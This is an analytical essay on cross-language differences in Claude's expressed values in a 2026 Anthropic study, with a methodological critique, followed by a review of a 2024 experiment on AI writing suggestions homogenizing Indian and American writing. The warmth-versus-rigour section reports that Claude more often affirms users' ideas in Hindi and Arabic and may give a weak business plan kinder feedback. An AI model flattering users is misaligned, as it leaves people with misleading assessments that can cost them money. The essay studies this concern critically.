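The method comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's reply to a subjective question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values it found in conversations. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match the role they were promised, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which could be labelled "personal agency", or using the job to learn new skills, which could be labelled "professional growth". The method produced 3,307 different values. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for values the model missed.

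The 2026 study built on this list:

1. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 broader ones.
2. They sampled conversations in which a user had set Claude a subjective task. They drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language.
3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation, about 105 million labels in all. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
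4. The researchers statistically removed the differences that task, topic and user values could account for.
5. They looked for values that tend to appear together and summarised them as four axes.

Each axis runs between two groups of values. For example, if encouragement and positivity each add 1 point toward warmth and accuracy subtracts 1, a conversation with all three scores 1 and a conversation with only accuracy scores −1. The real weights are less simple, but a few values still dominate each axis.

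The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations. *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, explains that this is 15% of the variation left after the controls. If the 339 values had appeared independently and counted equally, four axes would have captured only about 1%, so the axes do reflect real patterns. The 15% is not the share that language explains, because most of the variation along the axes is between conversations in the same language.

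The axes may leave out much of what matters most for culture. Such axes mainly reflect common values, but three quarters of the values that Huang and colleagues found each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations. One of their examples of a rare value is filial piety, the duty of children to their parents. The four axes mostly describe Claude's manner, such as how encouraging or cautious it is. They do not show whether Claude's views on divorce or abortion differ between Arabic and Dutch.

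### Warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in Russian

Anthropic reports these extremes among the 20 languages:

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigour: English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

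Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

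The text of the study ranks the languages but doesn't state how far apart they are. The differences it gives for the three models on the same axes are small. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations, and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time (50% would mean no difference). With about 15,000 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that users would notice a difference.

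Accommodation and respect for the user's preferences count towards both deference and brevity, so Arabic's position at the end of two axes is partly one finding reported twice. The ends of an axis are also not always opposites. According to The Decoder, more warmth tended to come with less rigour, but candour and execution could appear together in one conversation. Claude's Indonesian replies leaned more towards execution than its replies in other languages did, but many may still have admitted uncertainty. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a commentary by a product manager who works on multilingual software, therefore overstates the finding when it says that Claude carries out requests in Indonesian without flagging its uncertainty.

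Unlike the questionnaires, this design doesn't depend on the order of answer options or on statements written for people. The users asked about their own problems, whereas Pourdavood had to write the requests for advice. The design also measures models' behaviour directly, which is useful since models' answers about themselves have predicted it poorly.

### Language, users or the labelling model

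An observational study can show that Claude's replies differ between languages, but it cannot easily show why. Anthropic suggests that training data may be the cause. Some languages have much more of it than others, and the text in one language may, for example, come largely from professional writing. The study did not test this explanation, and differences between the users could produce the same results.

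The controls remove only some of those differences. Two people may ask for the same kind of help on the same topic, one with a joke and a compliment and the other in a single blunt line. In the 2025 study, the labelling model recorded only values users stated explicitly, and it found none in 54.9% of conversations. A similar rule in the 2026 study would miss most differences in tone. This could matter a good deal, because Anthropic lists mirroring the user's tone and formality among Sonnet 4.6's distinctive behaviours. If people who write to Claude in Hindi are friendlier, Claude may only be mirroring their friendliness.

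The people who write to Claude in a given language are also a self-selected group. Many Indians write to Claude in English, and those who choose Hindi may differ from them in age, education or reasons for using Claude. Comparing Hindi and Russian conversations is therefore not the same as comparing Indians and Russians.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by translating Hindi users' messages into Russian and Russian users' messages into Hindi, then sending Claude both the originals and the translations. If the replies to the Hindi users stayed warm in Russian, the users' requests or style would be the more likely cause, but if replies were warm whenever the message was in Hindi, the more likely cause would be the language.

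The labels may also depend on language. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. Hindi speakers normally address strangers with a polite word for "you", and a labelling model that counted this word as warmth would rate ordinary Hindi replies as warmer than they are. Anthropic checked the method by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation is a sensible test because the labels should stay the same when only the language changes, but Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias.

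Figures for earlier Claude models suggest comprehension is a minor problem in Hindi and Arabic. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists their scores on a translated general-knowledge test as a percentage of their English scores. Across models, these ranged from 80.1% to 96.7% in Hindi and 84.7% to 96.9% in Arabic, but only 46.1% to 78.9% in Yoruba. A model that answers exam questions well in Hindi might still judge the warmth of a Hindi reply differently from a native speaker.

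Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It did, however, report that Claude's values vary in ways it did not deliberately choose. As evidence that the method works, Anthropic points out that the models' profiles match what users and staff say about them. But, as The Decoder notes, Anthropic had described the models in these terms itself, so the match is not an independent check.

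One of the matches may not hold, because Anthropic's figures suggest that Opus 4.6 leaned most towards rigour, not Opus 4.7 as Anthropic writes. The positions are distances from the overall average, and each model supplied a third of the sample, so the three should add up to zero. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour, which would put Opus 4.7 only about 0.07 towards rigour.

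### Would users want the difference?

Fully explaining the differences would not show whether they are good for users. Anthropic says it does not know how much of the variation is desirable, because languages have different conversational norms. hilaryan argues that some of the warmth in Hindi may reflect such norms and some is almost certainly an accident of the training data. hilaryan also argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would be a bias too. Distinguishing the norms from the accidents would require people who know the language well, and the study did not ask any users what they thought of the replies.

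Asking users would help, but a user can like a reply that serves them badly. Someone in Delhi who shows Claude a weak business plan may prefer encouragement, and may then lose their savings. Criticism can be both polite and clear, so it would be useful to test whether Claude points out the same flaws in the plan to Hindi speakers as to Russian speakers. The four axes don't test this, because they measure which values a reply expresses and not whether its assessment is right.

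Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users, across many languages, explained how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Their answers do not show whether feedback in Hindi is too kind. Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and comparing the answers with the values in Claude's replies.

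### Indians and Americans writing with suggestions

A model can also affect people who never ask it a question. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans, recruited online, who had always lived in their country of birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. When they paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept with a key or ignore by continuing to type.

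The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy in telling the groups apart, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

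The program could hardly tell apart the emails of people who had suggestions, since always guessing "Indian" would be right for 55% of them. The emails were requests for leave, so people had no reason to mention biryani or Thanksgiving. This suggests that the suggestions changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

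The title's claim that the writing became more Western is less certain. Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who had none, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who had none. The suggestions moved the Indians towards the Americans' natural style by a Cohen's d of 0.22 and the Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. But the model's text made up 53% of the Indians' writing on average, compared with 42% of the Americans', so the Indians' larger shift may come partly from heavier use. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably regard the heavier use as a cultural finding in its own right, but it leaves open how much of the shift comes from a Western slant in the suggestions. Testing another group of Indians, with suggestions from a model that had been told they were Indian, would help to answer that.

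The model's first suggestions did have a Western slant. They were always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival, although the model adapted once the writer had typed something Indian. The suggestions had little effect on what the Indian participants chose. Three of the 36 with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without, and 13.9% of those with suggestions chose Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without.

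Agarwal and colleagues also found that the Indians' texts lost cultural detail when they wrote with AI suggestions. One person who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while another who had them wrote about family gatherings, happiness and warmth. These examples were selected, and they don't entirely match the researchers' description. They say that firecrackers and regional kinds of biryani were missing from the texts written with AI, but their examples of those texts mention fireworks and Hyderabadi biryani. It would be better evidence if native readers scored all the texts for detail without knowing which had AI help.

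The claim that Americans gained more from the suggestions is the weakest. Both groups wrote faster, and the time they saved did not differ significantly. The Americans scored higher only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts four, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1. This measure penalises the group that accepts more suggestions, which was the Indians.

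### Why tests of a model's answers miss this effect

The tests in the earlier sections could not have detected the convergence, because they all score the model's output and the convergence appears in what people write. Each suggestion may be harmless. One Indian participant accepted a suggestion that described Diwali as a time for family gatherings, which is true. A model could answer every factual question about Diwali correctly, predict how Indians feel about it, and still suggest that phrase to thousands of people who would otherwise have written about Lakshmi or the lamps at their grandmother's house. To measure the loss, researchers need to know what similar people write without the model, which is why the experiment had a control group.

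Better local knowledge would not necessarily solve the problem. The suggestions also made texts within each group, Indians and Americans, more alike. A model that always suggested Diwali and biryani to Indians would be less Western, but a Christian from Kerala might have to delete Diwali to write about Christmas.

The effect could eventually reach the human data that researchers use to judge models. Wu and Piper already had to replace some of their human morals because they suspected AI help. Agarwal and colleagues warn that text written with AI suggestions will also enter later models' training data. If people's writing converges on a model's style, the model will look more human when compared with that writing, even if it has learned nothing more about the people.
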